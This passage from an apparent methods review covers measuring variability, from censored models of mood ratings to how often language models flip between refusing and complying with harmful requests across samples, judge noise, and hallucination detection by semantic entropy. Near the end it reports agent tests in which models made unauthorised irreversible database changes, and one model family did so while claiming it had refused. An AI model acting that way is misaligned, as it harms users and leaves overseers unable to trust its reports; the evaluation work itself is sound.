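The correction divides each person's standard deviation by the largest one possible at that person's mean, which gives a *relative standard deviation*. On a scale from 0 to 10, the limit is roughly $\sqrt{m(10-m)}$ for a mean of $m$. A person with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 has a limit of 2.2 and a relative standard deviation of 0.46. A person with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 has a limit of 4.6 and a relative standard deviation of 0.44. The second person's standard deviation is twice as large, but their relative standard deviation is slightly smaller.

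Mario Wenzel and Thomas Kubiak objected that the index often fails to remove the link between mean and variability. According to *Neuroticism is Associated With Greater Affective Variability* (Wenzel, Ringwald and colleagues, 2024), the index left the link in place in about half of the data sets Wenzel and Kubiak examined and reversed it in about a third. *Reply to Wenzel and Kubiak* (2020) maintained that mean levels of negative emotion define neuroticism best. A reanalysis, *Variability in negative affect is an important feature of neuroticism above mean negative affect* (Wenzel, Rowland and colleagues, 2022), concluded that variability still mattered beyond the mean after allowing for measurement problems.

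### Censored location-scale models

Another way to deal with a bounded scale is to model how the bound changes the data. Suppose two people's sadness fluctuates equally, with a standard deviation of 2 points on a scale from 0 to 10. One person's sadness fluctuates around 2 and the other's around an underlying level of −2, so only a large change in the second person's mood produces a rating above zero. The questionnaire records every level below zero as zero, so the first person's recorded ratings will have a standard deviation of 1.7 and the second person's only 0.5.

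A value is *censored* if the record shows only that the true value lies at or beyond some limit. The second person's ratings are censored 84% of the time. A *censored location-scale model* assumes that person $i$ has an underlying mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ that the scale doesn't cut off. A rating $x_{ij}$ then contributes

$$
p(x_{ij}\mid\mu_i,\sigma_i)=
\begin{cases}
\dfrac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\phi\!\left(\dfrac{x_{ij}-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right) & \text{if } x_{ij}>0,\\[2ex]
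\Phi\!\left(\dfrac{0-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right) & \text{if } x_{ij}=0,
\end{cases}
$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and $\Phi$ is again the share of the curve below it. A zero counts as evidence that the underlying value was somewhere below the floor, not that it was exactly zero. (The top of the scale gets the same treatment.) To study neuroticism, the model lets both the mean and the logarithm of the standard deviation depend on a person's neuroticism score, and estimates the two effects together.

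A team led by Nina Mader of Leipzig University used this model in *Emotional (in)stability* (2023). The team first tested the method on simulated data, then applied it to 13 data sets with 2,518 people (Leipzig University, 2023). The published simulations included 200 people with 30 daily ratings each, on a scale from 1 to 5, in three situations. The table shows each method's estimate of how much the logarithm of the standard deviation rises per point of neuroticism. A true effect of 0.15 means that each extra point makes the standard deviation about 16% larger.

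| | Neuroticism raises only the mean | Neuroticism raises only the variability | Neuroticism raises both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings at the floor | 21% | 12% | 23% |
| **True effect on variability** | **0** | **0.15** | **0.15** |
| Raw standard deviation | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Raw standard deviation, adjusted for the mean | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Relative standard deviation | −0.19 | 0.14 | −0.14 |
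| Relative standard deviation, weighted | −0.08 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Location-scale model without censoring | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Censored location-scale model | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

When neuroticism didn't affect the mean, every method estimated its effect on variability fairly accurately. When it did affect the mean, only the censored model worked both with and without a real effect on variability. The raw standard deviation showed a strong effect where none existed, and adding each person's mean to the regression removed only about half of it. The relative standard deviation understated a real effect. Its weighted version, which gives more weight to people whose means leave them more room to vary, reduced a real effect of 0.15 to nearly zero. This kind of correction could therefore have hidden a real link between neuroticism and variability in the pooled studies.

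The simulations somewhat favour the censored model, because they generated the data from the same bell curves and cut-offs that the model assumes. The table reports only one simulated data set for each situation, so small differences between methods mean little. The large errors are several times the width of the statistical uncertainty, which makes them harder to dismiss.

According to the study's abstract in Neuroscience News' *Neuroticism Amplifies Negative Emotions and Mood Fluctuations*, the team found clear evidence in the real data that more neurotic people's negative emotions vary more. Accounting for censoring made a large difference in one data set, which had 78 people with neuroticism scores and about a quarter of its negative emotion ratings at the floor. The location-scale model gave an effect of 0.24 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.42) without censoring and 0.13 (−0.04 to 0.30) with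 it, so this data set alone couldn't establish the link. The same people's ratings of positive emotion were almost never at the floor, and both models gave an effect of 0.06 for those.

Averaging the ratings before the analysis can make matters worse. Arslan (2023), in *Multilevel censored location-scale models*, describes two people who rate their happiness on a scale that stops at 100. One answers 94, 95, 96 and 95, and the other 90, 100, 100 and 90. Both average 95, but the second person's true average is probably higher because the scale cut off the two best days. Arslan also simulated a variable that changed how much people fluctuate from day to day but not how much their long-run averages differ. An analysis of the averages wrongly found that the variable had an effect of 0.16 on how much long-run averages differ. With only 12% of ratings at the ceiling, this false effect rose to about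 0.3.

### A measure with fewer ratings at the floor

Wenzel and colleagues (2024) changed the measure instead of the bound. In 14 data sets with 2,389 participants and 174,423 observations, they examined both negative emotion and *affect balance*, a person's positive emotion minus their negative emotion at each moment. Few people report much negative emotion on an ordinary day, but most report a moderate amount of positive emotion, so affect balance seldom reaches the end of its scale.

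Variability depended much less strongly on the mean for affect balance (standardised link −0.32) than for negative emotion (0.75). After controlling for the mean and its square, the association between neuroticism and variability was 0.18 for affect balance and 0.07 for negative emotion (95% interval 0.04 to 0.10).

Lower skew may explain only part of that increase. Affect balance also includes positive emotion, whose variability had an association of 0.12 with neuroticism, and combining two imperfect measures of emotional change can produce a stronger association than either alone. The higher figure is therefore good evidence that neurotic people's overall mood varies more, but it doesn't show that 0.07 underestimates the association for negative emotion.

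Participants in the 14 data sets also reported their neuroticism in a separate questionnaire, which allows a direct test of variability as a predictor. Mean affect balance explained 15.4% of the differences in neuroticism between people, and adding variability raised this to 17.4%. In the data set of 78 people from the 2023 study, mean negative emotion explained 6.0% and adding variability raised this to 7.4%, a gain that chance could easily produce. Variability adds some information to the mean, but the gain on these outcomes is small, even with dozens of measurements per person.

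### How stable a person's variability is

Variability can predict something later only if it persists. Mader and colleagues used censored location-scale models on two groups of people who completed two rounds of daily ratings, three months apart in one group and 16 months apart in the other. After accounting for measurement noise, people's variability in the two rounds had an estimated correlation of 0.60. The variability estimates had a reliability of about 0.64, so their correlation between rounds would be only about $0.60 \times 0.64 = 0.38$.

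The 14 data sets gave higher figures. Variability in negative emotion had a reliability of 0.84, and its one-year stability was 0.71 in the two data sets that allowed a comparison. These figures are for uncorrected variability, which correlated at 0.59 with the mean. The mean had a reliability of 0.98, so it probably contributed some of the variability's apparent reliability. But Mader and colleagues suggest that earlier work on bounded scales may have underestimated the reliability and stability of variability. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

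Variability may also change with a person's circumstances. In exploratory analyses, Mader and colleagues found signs that it changed in one group when people moved from studying to working life, and in the other with the COVID-19 pandemic. In the 14 data sets, it also depended on momentary mood. People high in neuroticism had larger swings than those low in neuroticism after feeling better than usual, but smaller swings after feeling worse than usual. One standard deviation per person averages over these opposite patterns.

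All these studies measure variability through people's own ratings, and some people may use more of a rating scale than others. *Assessing Validity and Bias of Within-Person Variability in Affect and Personality* tested for this in 399 people over seven days by also having them rate features of images. If scale use drove the results, people with variable emotion ratings should also have had variable image ratings. Only one of ten correlations was significant. But the study also found that two measures of emotional variability agreed too poorly to be interchangeable, and that links with well-being depended on which one researchers used. An evaluator could run a similar check by comparing the variability that different judges or scoring instructions produce for the same responses.

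### Group predictions and individual verdicts

A reliability of 0.64 does little harm to predictions about groups. If true variability had a correlation of 0.3 with some outcome, estimated variability would have a correlation of 0.24 with it, and a researcher would need about 135 people instead of 85 for an 80% chance of detecting the link. Errors in individual estimates largely cancel out in comparisons of large groups.

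The errors don't cancel out for one person. If true variability and the errors both follow bell curves, only about 56% of the people with the highest tenth of estimates truly belong to the most variable tenth. Given the stability of 0.60, only about 31% would belong to it several months later. Picking people at random would give 10%, so the estimates are informative, but more than two thirds of the people picked would be wrong for the later period.

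An estimate of variability from five samples of a prompt could easily be less reliable. In the middle case of the earlier reliability table, reliability was 0.29, and only about 35% of the prompts with the highest estimates would actually be among the most variable tenth, even at the setting sampled. An evaluator could reasonably use such estimates to choose which prompts to sample again, but not to declare a particular prompt safe or dangerous.

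### Harm scores that are mostly zero

None of these studies involved language models, so applying their findings to harm scores is an inference. A safety test in which most responses score zero resembles a questionnaire on which most people report no negative emotion. The raw standard deviation could therefore predict failures merely because it rises with the mean.

In simulations by Mader's team, adding the mean score to the regression removed only about half of the false effect. An evaluator should at least allow the effect of the mean to be curved, and preferably fit a censored model to the individual scores. The relative standard deviation would be a poor substitute, since one harmless reply that happened to score 1 could make a nearly perfect prompt look highly variable. For example, scores of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1 have the largest standard deviation possible for whole-number scores with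 that mean.

The censored model would also be harder to fit to samples from prompts than it was to people's ratings. In eight of the data sets that Mader's team analysed, between 6% and 24% of the ratings of negative emotion were at the floor. If a prompt instead scored zero 84% of the time, like the person whose sadness fluctuated around −2, five samples would all be zero 42% of the time and would include at most one score above zero 82% of the time. A run of zeros suggests only that the underlying mean is well below the floor relative to the standard deviation, and neither can be estimated separately from it. The estimate for such a prompt would come almost entirely from the other prompts and the assumed bell curve. Refuse-or-comply labels are the extreme case, because they never show how far a response lies from the threshold.

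That assumption may be wrong for refusals. Sadness plausibly rises gradually until it reaches the first point on the scale, but whether an AI model refuses may be settled first, with the degree of harm varying only among the answers it does give. If so, a zero is a different kind of response, not a very low degree of harm. A better statistical model would then estimate the chance of a refusal separately from the severity of the other replies. The scores 0, 0, 1, 4 and 10 from the opening example could fit either account, and five samples are too few to tell which is right.

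An evaluator could also follow the example of affect balance and use a score that can go below zero. The judge could give negative scores to replies that refuse firmly or steer the user towards something safe, and scores near zero to hesitant refusals. Fewer responses would then get the same score, and the scores would reflect differences among refusals. This score would measure something slightly different from harm, as affect balance does from negative emotion, so the evaluator would have to check that the new score's variability still predicts harmful replies.

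## Experiments that repeat harmful requests across seeds and temperatures

The most direct evidence on how much refusals vary comes from studies that send the same harmful request to a model many times. The broadest is *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, December 2025, revised October 2026), which tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 requests. Of these, 491 come from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench, two standard collections. All are plainly worded, with no added text designed to defeat safety training. The study sampled each model five times per request at each of the temperatures 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, producing 70,080 responses.

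A judge labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Larsen then gave each prompt a *Safety Stability Index*, which is the share of its samples with the commonest label:

$$\mathrm{SSI} = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N},$$

where $n_c$ is the number of samples with label $c$ and $N$ is 20. A prompt with 20 refusals has an index of 1. One request for copyrighted text got 11 partial answers, 7 full ones and 2 refusals, so its index was 0.55. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8, and counts it as flipping if its samples have more than one label.

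| Model | Flips, all 20 samples | Unstable | Flips at 0 | Flips at 0.3 | Flips at 0.7 | Flips at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 6.7% | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 10.4% | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% |

The average flip rate within a temperature rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1.0. Llama's rate more than quadrupled, while Qwen 3's hardly changed above temperature 0.3.

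The first column is not comparable with the last four because flip rates rise with the number of samples. If a prompt gets its less common label 5% of the time, it has a 23% chance of flipping in five samples and a 64% chance in 20. The first column also includes the effect of temperature. A prompt that always got refusals at the two lower temperatures and full compliance at the two higher ones would have an index of 0.5, but no within-prompt variance at any single temperature.

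The index also depends on the number of samples, and taking only a few makes prompts look more stable than they are. A prompt that is equally likely to get a refusal or full compliance has an average index of 0.69 with five samples and 0.59 with 20.

The index also ignores the ranking of the labels from refusal to partial answer to full answer. A prompt with twelve refusals and eight partial answers gets 0.6, and so does a prompt with twelve refusals and eight full answers. If the three labels are scored 0, 1 and 2, the second prompt has four times the variance of the first.

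Partial answers account for many of the flips. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of prompts flipped. The figure fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial answers as compliance and to 11.4% when Larsen counted them as refusals. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites the study as showing that sampling changes the safety decision on about a quarter of prompts, but the share is closer to one in nine for an evaluator who counts only full compliance as a failure.

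### Copyright requests

Larsen sorted the requests into 12 topics by keyword. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89% were unstable, with an average index of 0.57 and full compliance 46% of the time. By comparison, 22% of the 118 hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests were unstable. Larsen suggests that models do not consistently treat reproducing copyrighted text as harmful.

These figures appear to describe Llama 3.1 8B as judged by a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. With that judge, 14.3% of all the prompts were unstable, or about 125. The copyright requests alone contain 100 unstable prompts, so they would make up most of the total. (The numbers don't fit together exactly. Copyright, hacking and misinformation together imply 132 unstable prompts, perhaps because some prompts fall under more than one topic.)

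Much of the difference in variability between prompts is therefore between copyright prompts and all the others. An evaluator could learn that from the topic, without sampling any prompt repeatedly. Estimating each prompt's variability is worth the extra sampling only if it also distinguishes between prompts on the same topic, and Larsen doesn't report how well it does.

A prompt's surface features also help somewhat in predicting its stability. Larsen trained a simple classifier on properties such as word count, average word length and the number of sensitive terms. Given one unstable prompt and one stable one, it would pick out the unstable one 73% of the time. Prompts with words like "bomb" tended to be slightly more stable, and prompts with several sentences slightly less. Larsen presents the analysis as exploratory, but the result suggests that such features could guide pooling, as in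 limma-trend.

### Variation that comes from the judge

Larsen used Claude 3.5 Haiku to judge the responses of all four models. A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, also labelled the responses of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of the 35,005 responses that both labelled. Their *Cohen's kappa* was 0.62, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

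The 89.1% agreement rate overstates the judges' reliability because most responses were clear refusals. Two judges who assigned labels at random, but used each label as often as these two did, would agree 71% of the time. Among the 7,072 responses that at least one judge did not call a refusal, the judges agreed on only 46%. A prompt's variability depends heavily on those responses. Switching from the Claude judge to the Llama judge raised the measured flip rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 27.3% to 32%.

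When Larsen kept only the responses on which the judges agreed, the flip rate for the two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. This 9.3-point drop is not a reliable measure of how much judge noise contributed to the flip rate. Larsen points out that the judges may share some errors, which this filter would not remove, and that they probably disagree most on borderline responses, so the filter also removes real variation. Dropping responses also leaves fewer samples per prompt, which by itself lowers the flip rate.

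When responses have identical text, any difference in their labels must come from the judge. At temperature zero, the Claude judge assigned mixed labels on one of the 643 prompts to which Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses, compared with 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5. Across all temperatures, the judge gave different labels to 0.44% of pairs of identical responses from Llama and 3.61% from Qwen 2.5.

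At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature zero came from the judge. If the judge were equally inconsistent on the other prompts, it would account for about 51. This estimate rests on only 154 prompts, so the judge could plausibly account for anywhere from about a third of the flips to all of them. The same calculation for Llama attributes one or two of about 45 flips to the judge. Larsen ran the judge, Claude, at its default temperature of 1.0, so part of this noise was avoidable.

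Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that judge noise differs between prompts, which makes it more harmful to a study of variability than uniform noise would be. Messing had three judge models repeatedly score a fixed set of 141 responses from models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. The variance between repeated scores of the same response ranged from 0.001 for specialised advice to 0.033 for sex crimes. With judges like these, prompts about sex crimes would look more variable even if the model always gave the same answer.

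Messing also found that this repeat-to-repeat noise contributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the average score, because it largely cancels out over many responses. The choice of judge contributed 43.8%. Evaluators who only want the average can therefore ignore the noise and focus on the choice of judge, but those who want each prompt's variance have to account for both.

The wording of the judge's prompt can also change the measured rate of harmful responses. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tried 12 versions of the judge's prompt on the same judge model, and the measured rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Using one version throughout a study keeps differences in wording from adding variation between samples, but the results still depend on the version chosen.

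Small judge models can also miss severe failures. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) compared local judge models with a GPT-5 judge. The smallest local model, with 4 billion parameters, gave a mild or passing grade to 44% of the cases that GPT-5 had rated as severe, compared with about 10% for the two largest.

### How many samples are enough

Larsen also tested how often a few samples give the same verdict as all 20. For each prompt, Larsen drew some of Llama 3.1 8B's 20 responses and compared their most common label with the most common label among all 20.

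| Samples drawn | Agreement with the 20-sample majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% |
| 3 | 95.1% |
| 5 | 96.3% |
| 10 | 97.8% |
| 20 | 100% |

Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt, and ten for decisions about deployment. The agreement rates in the table are too high because the tested samples are also part of the reference. The last row is 100% by construction. The first row, for one sample, is the average stability index, because a randomly chosen sample matches the most common label with a probability equal to that label's share.

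The overlap between the samples and the reference matters more at a single temperature, where the reference has only five samples. One sample matched the reference 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0, while three samples matched it 99.7% and 94.8% of the time. Larsen concludes that agreement above 97% at the higher temperatures requires all five seeds, but those five samples are the reference, so they always match it. If a prompt gets full compliance 40% of the time and refusals otherwise, five new samples have a 32% chance of being mostly compliant.

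Gautam and colleagues found the same problem with graded scores. They ran eight Norwegian safety scenarios ten times on each model and converted the judge's grades to a scale from 0 to 100. For models with ordinary safety training, the average score from one run typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points. With nine runs, the difference was 0.9 points, and they conclude that a ten-run average is stable to within about one point.

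That drop is almost exactly what the overlap produces. If single runs have variance $s^2$, the average of $k$ runs drawn from the ten differs from the ten-run average with variance

$$s^2\left(\frac{1}{k}-\frac{1}{10}\right).$$

If $s$ is the standard deviation of a single run, the expected squared gap between the average of the runs so far and the average of all ten is $0.9s^2$ after one run and about $0.011s^2$ after nine, which is 81 times smaller. The typical gap should therefore shrink by a factor of nine, from 8.3 points to 0.9. The distance to the true long-run average shrinks much more slowly, from about 8.7 points with one run to 2.8 with ten. Ten runs may still be enough to detect the differences of 5 to 20 points that Gautam and colleagues have in mind, but the smallest of these would be close to the noise.

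A majority label is also easy to estimate. Suppose a prompt gets full compliance 30% of the time and refusals otherwise. Three samples would have a majority of refusals 78% of the time, and 20 samples would do so 95% of the time. Taking more samples makes the "refusal" label more consistent, but the label omits the 30% failure rate. Evaluators therefore can't use Larsen's sample sizes to decide how many samples they need to measure a failure rate, let alone a variance.

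### Fewer prompts, more samples

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, February 2026) used about a tenth as many prompts as Larsen but sampled each one more often. It took 90 requests from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety test based on regulations and company policies, with five from each of 18 risk categories. It ran each request on GPT-4o, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B, sampling each model 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8.

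GPT-4o mini judged the responses. Any response that was not both safe and coherent counted as a failure, including garbled text. The judge also had to fail any reply that did not explicitly refuse a harmful request, even if the reply was harmless.

Broadwater's April 2026 paper, the source of the calibration run described earlier, covers the same models and settings but gives the number of prompts as about 225. The February figure is more believable. That paper lists the 18 categories by name and counts 72,620 judged responses in total. The main experiment would need 61,200 responses with 90 prompts and 153,000 with 225. (In the February paper, 225 is a hypothetical number of prompts in a cost estimate.)

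The two papers also report different effects of temperature. In the April paper, failure rates rise with temperature, and the rise is clearer when each prompt is sampled more times. In the February paper, the rates for three of the models barely changed between temperatures 0 and 0.8, while GPT-OSS's fell from about 8% to 3%. Garbled text made up 6.1 percentage points of GPT-OSS's 7.8% failure rate at temperature 0, so the rate may have fallen only because the model produced less garbled text at 0.8.

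In the calibration run, raising Gemma 3N's temperature from 0 to 1.0 added only about two percentage points to its failure rate of 5.5%. The same model failed 19.5% of the time at temperature 0 on the 90 prompts of the main experiment, so changing the prompts affected the failure rate much more than changing the temperature did.

Broadwater mainly argues that sampling each prompt only a few times hides differences between models. With three samples per prompt at temperature 0, Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS scored 0.989. With 100 samples per prompt at the same temperature, their failure rates were 19.5% and 7.8%.

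Most of that contrast must come from something other than deeper sampling, perhaps a difference in how the judge scored the responses. Three samples per prompt estimate the average failure rate less precisely than 100 do, but they don't underestimate it on average. The shallow test gives 1 point for a safe response, half a point for a missing refusal and nothing for other failures. Under those rules, the label rates from the 100-sample test imply scores of about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS. The reported scores differ from these by at least four times what chance would normally produce with three samples per prompt.

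The share of prompts with at least one failure climbs as samples accumulate. The April paper describes this as failure rates starting near zero and climbing. The February paper corrects that description, noting that the average failure rate is already above zero with one sample per prompt.

The comparison between models also depends on what counts as a failure. If only harmful content counts, Gemma fails 4.3 times as often as GPT-OSS. Adding missing refusals raises the ratio to 11.4, and adding garbled text lowers it to 2.5.

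Sampling an individual prompt many times is still valuable. Broadwater found that estimates settled after roughly 20 to 50 samples, at which point they are usable but still rough. For a prompt that fails 10% of the time, the standard error of the estimated failure rate is 6.7 percentage points with 20 samples, 4.2 with 50 and 3 with 100.

*Beyond Simulations*, a study of mental-health chatbots, put 30 questions about suicide to four models 100 times each and compared how often the models answered directly at each level of risk. The data could show how much the answers to each question vary, but the comparison uses only the averages.

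### Newer and larger models

Larsen asks whether larger models are more stable. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on open models with up to 27 billion parameters. The researchers wanted to preserve refusals at high temperatures, and first measured how many the models lost. Seven models answered 2,650 prompts, about half of them harmful, once at temperature zero and ten times at each of three higher temperatures. For the prompts that each model refused at temperature zero, the table gives the share with at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples.

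| Model | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 15.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 6.8% | 14.5% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 10.5% | 20.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 10.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 14.2% | 28.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 16.9% | 38.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.2% | 25.1% |

Model size didn't predict stability among these three models. The largest, Qwen 3.8 27B, lost more refusals than the smallest, Qwen 3.5 9B, and the middle-sized Gemma was the least stable.

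The two studies got very different results for Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature 1.0, 23.6% of its prompts flipped in five samples in Larsen's study, compared with 3.2% in ten samples in Howard and colleagues' study. Howard and colleagues only counted changes from refusal to non-refusal, used different prompts and judged identical responses only once, so the same text could not receive different labels. When sampling from Llama, they also discarded unlikely tokens before each pick, while Larsen kept every token available. Temperature alone therefore doesn't fully describe a sampling setting, and a flip rate depends on the model, prompts, judge and software together.

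The judging may also miss some flips. A panel of three judge models labeled each response by majority vote, and its label matched the human majority on 45 of 50 responses. In all five disagreements, the panel labeled the response a refusal and most of the humans did not.

The evidence on the strongest current models comes from tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models five times on each of 110 ordinary office tasks with hidden risks, such as scheduling a meeting about an employee's performance without revealing the subject on a shared calendar. GPT-6 Astra avoided unsafe actions in all five attempts on 72.7% of the tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 on 37.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 23.6% and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 9.1%.

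Gemini was safe at least once on 46.4% of the tasks and DeepSeek on 51.8%, so their outcomes were mixed on about 23% and 43% of the tasks, respectively. The initial tasks were selected because GPT-5.6 Sol acted unsafely on them in two of three runs, so the set probably has more borderline tasks than ordinary office work does. The requests themselves were harmless, so this tests judgement during a task more than refusal.

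Agent tests can eliminate judge noise by using a program to score outcomes. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) ran nine models on 20 tasks in simulated business databases, mostly with 8 or 16 runs per task, all at temperature 0.6. A program compared the database before and after each run and recorded any unauthorised, irreversible change as damage. On a task that required approval before an irreversible change, Llama 3.3 70B did damage in 12 of 16 runs, GPT-OSS 120B in 12 of 32 and Claude Opus 4.6 in 5 of 32.

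No model did damage on every run of any task. A program recorded the damage, so an inconsistent judge can't explain why results varied between runs. One family of models made the unauthorised change while stating that it had refused, so a judge who read only the transcript would have missed the damage. Khurdi's title is stronger than other evidence supports, though, because DeepSeek was unsafe in all five attempts on 48% of the office tasks.

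### Instability and compliance within the same samples

One result in Larsen appears to support using variability as a predictor. Within each model, prompts that the model fully complied with more often had lower stability indexes, with rank correlations between −0.47 and −0.70. Larsen takes this to mean that models respond inconsistently to borderline requests.

Part of the correlation is arithmetic. If refusal is a prompt's commonest label, then

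$$\mathrm{SSI} = 1 - \text{share of full compliance} - \text{share of partial compliance}.$$

With 20 samples, replacing one refusal with full compliance lowers the index by 0.05. If there were no partial answers and refusals were always in the majority, the rank correlation would be exactly −1 for any model. Partial answers weaken it, because they lower the index without raising the rate of full compliance. Prompts that mostly get full compliance also weaken it, because more compliance raises their index.

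Computing the index and the compliance rate from separate sets of samples would remove the direct overlap. But apart from the partial answers, both would still measure the same thing, because the compliance rate determines the variance of yes-or-no labels.

In Khurdi's development runs, 13 combinations of model and task produced damage, and their damage rates differed no more than chance would produce if all 13 had the same true rate. Rates did differ detectably among 7 such combinations from five other models. With so few combinations, the first result could easily have missed real differences. But if the tasks that sometimes fail all fail at similar rates, their variances are also similar, so variance can't distinguish between them.

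Larsen and Broadwater both measure instability, but neither uses it to predict a separate outcome. Larsen has released data that would allow a first attempt. An evaluator could score the three labels 0, 1 and 2, estimate each prompt's mean and variance from the five samples at temperature 0.3, and test whether adding the variance to the mean improves predictions of full compliance at temperature 1.0. For Llama 3.1 8B, only about 111 of the 876 prompts have mixed labels at temperature 0.3, and many of those are probably copyright requests. The test would therefore need to control for topic, and it would provide much less information than a sample of 876 prompts normally would.

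## Tests of whether varied answers predict wrong or unsafe ones

When a language model answers the same factual question differently each time, its answers are more likely to be wrong. Researchers have tested this link on thousands of questions, mostly with *semantic entropy*, a measure of how widely a model's answers to one prompt are spread over different meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the current form of the method, building on a 2023 paper by three of the same researchers. Semantic entropy is the best-tested way to use a prompt's variability as a predictor, although it predicts wrong answers rather than unsafe ones.

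### Grouping answers by meaning

Answers to factual questions don't come with scores from 0 to 10, so they have no variance in the usual sense. Farquhar and colleagues instead sort the answers into groups that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" both answer a question about the capital of France in the same way, so they go in one group. A second language model does the comparing. If group $c$ contains a share $p_c$ of the answers, the semantic entropy is

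$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c .$$

One of their example questions is what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The right answer is a protein variant called KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes answers G12D. Suppose three of five answers are G12C and two are G12D. The entropy is then $-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.4\ln 0.4) = 0.67$. It would be 0 if all five agreed and $\ln 5 = 1.61$ if all five differed. An entropy based on exact wording would be 1.61 whenever all five answers were worded differently, even if they meant the same thing.

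This simple version only counts answers. The main version adds up the probabilities that the model assigned to the answers in each group, then rescales the totals so that they sum to 1.

Errors in grouping answers can look like variability, as can an inconsistent judge. In one example, a model was asked when a British satellite broadcaster launched its digital service. It answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The method put these answers in different groups and wrongly predicted an error.

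### How well it predicts wrong answers

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions. They computed the entropy from ten answers to each question, sampled at temperature 1.0, then generated one more answer at temperature 0.1 and checked whether it was right.

The measure of success was *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gives 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790. An entropy based on exact wording averaged 0.691, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activity averaged 0.687. A method called P(True), in which the model is shown its own answers and asked whether the main one is true, averaged 0.698.

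The checked answer was sampled separately from the ten used to compute the entropy, and at a different temperature. The experiment therefore shows that variability at one sampling setting can predict failures at another, at least for factual questions.

A second experiment used fewer samples. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 little-known people, and the researchers labelled 150 claims from the biographies as true or false. For each claim, they produced questions that the claim might answer, and had GPT-4 answer each question three more times. They then calculated the entropy of those three answers plus the original claim, and averaged it over the questions. This average predicted false claims better than either of the two alternatives they tried.

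### A Bayesian estimate from two to five answers

Sampling ten answers per question can take a lot of compute. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) used a Bayesian model to detect hallucinations from fewer answers.

The model begins with a Dirichlet prior on the probabilities of the possible meanings, which has the same effect as having already seen half an answer with each meaning ($\alpha = 0.5$). If there are $K$ possible meanings, and $c_j$ of the $N$ answers have meaning $j$, the expected entropy is

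$$\mathbb{E}[H] = \psi(K\alpha + N + 1) - \sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha + c_j}{K\alpha + N}\,\psi(\alpha + c_j + 1),$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, which any statistics package can compute. Five identical answers have a raw entropy of zero. The formula gives 0.23 if there are two possible meanings and 0.42 if there are three, since the model might have produced another meaning on a sixth try.

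$K$ is unknown for a new question, so Ciosek and colleagues learned a prior for it from other questions. For each combination of model and question set, they generated 100 answers to each of 1,000 questions. They used the first 200 questions to learn how often a question's answers had one meaning, two meanings and so on, and the other 800 for testing. The estimate for a new question averages over every value of $K$ compatible with the meanings already seen. If $K$ were equally likely to be two or three, five identical answers would get an entropy of 0.33.

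The next step uses the model's own probabilities. If the model assigned a probability of 0.9 to one exact answer, the meaning of that answer must have a probability of at least 0.9. With three possible meanings, this lowers the maximum entropy from 1.10 to 0.39. An answer with a probability of 0.05 rules out very little. The statistical model discards every set of probabilities that violates these limits.

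The method can also be used to set how many answers to sample for each question. The Bayesian estimate of the entropy has a variance, which measures how uncertain the estimate still is. Sampling continues until that variance is small enough, so difficult questions get more answers than easy ones. The paper prints the inequality for this rule the wrong way round, but its explanation makes the intention clear.

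The table shows the AUROC for Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA when the model answers every question the same number of times.

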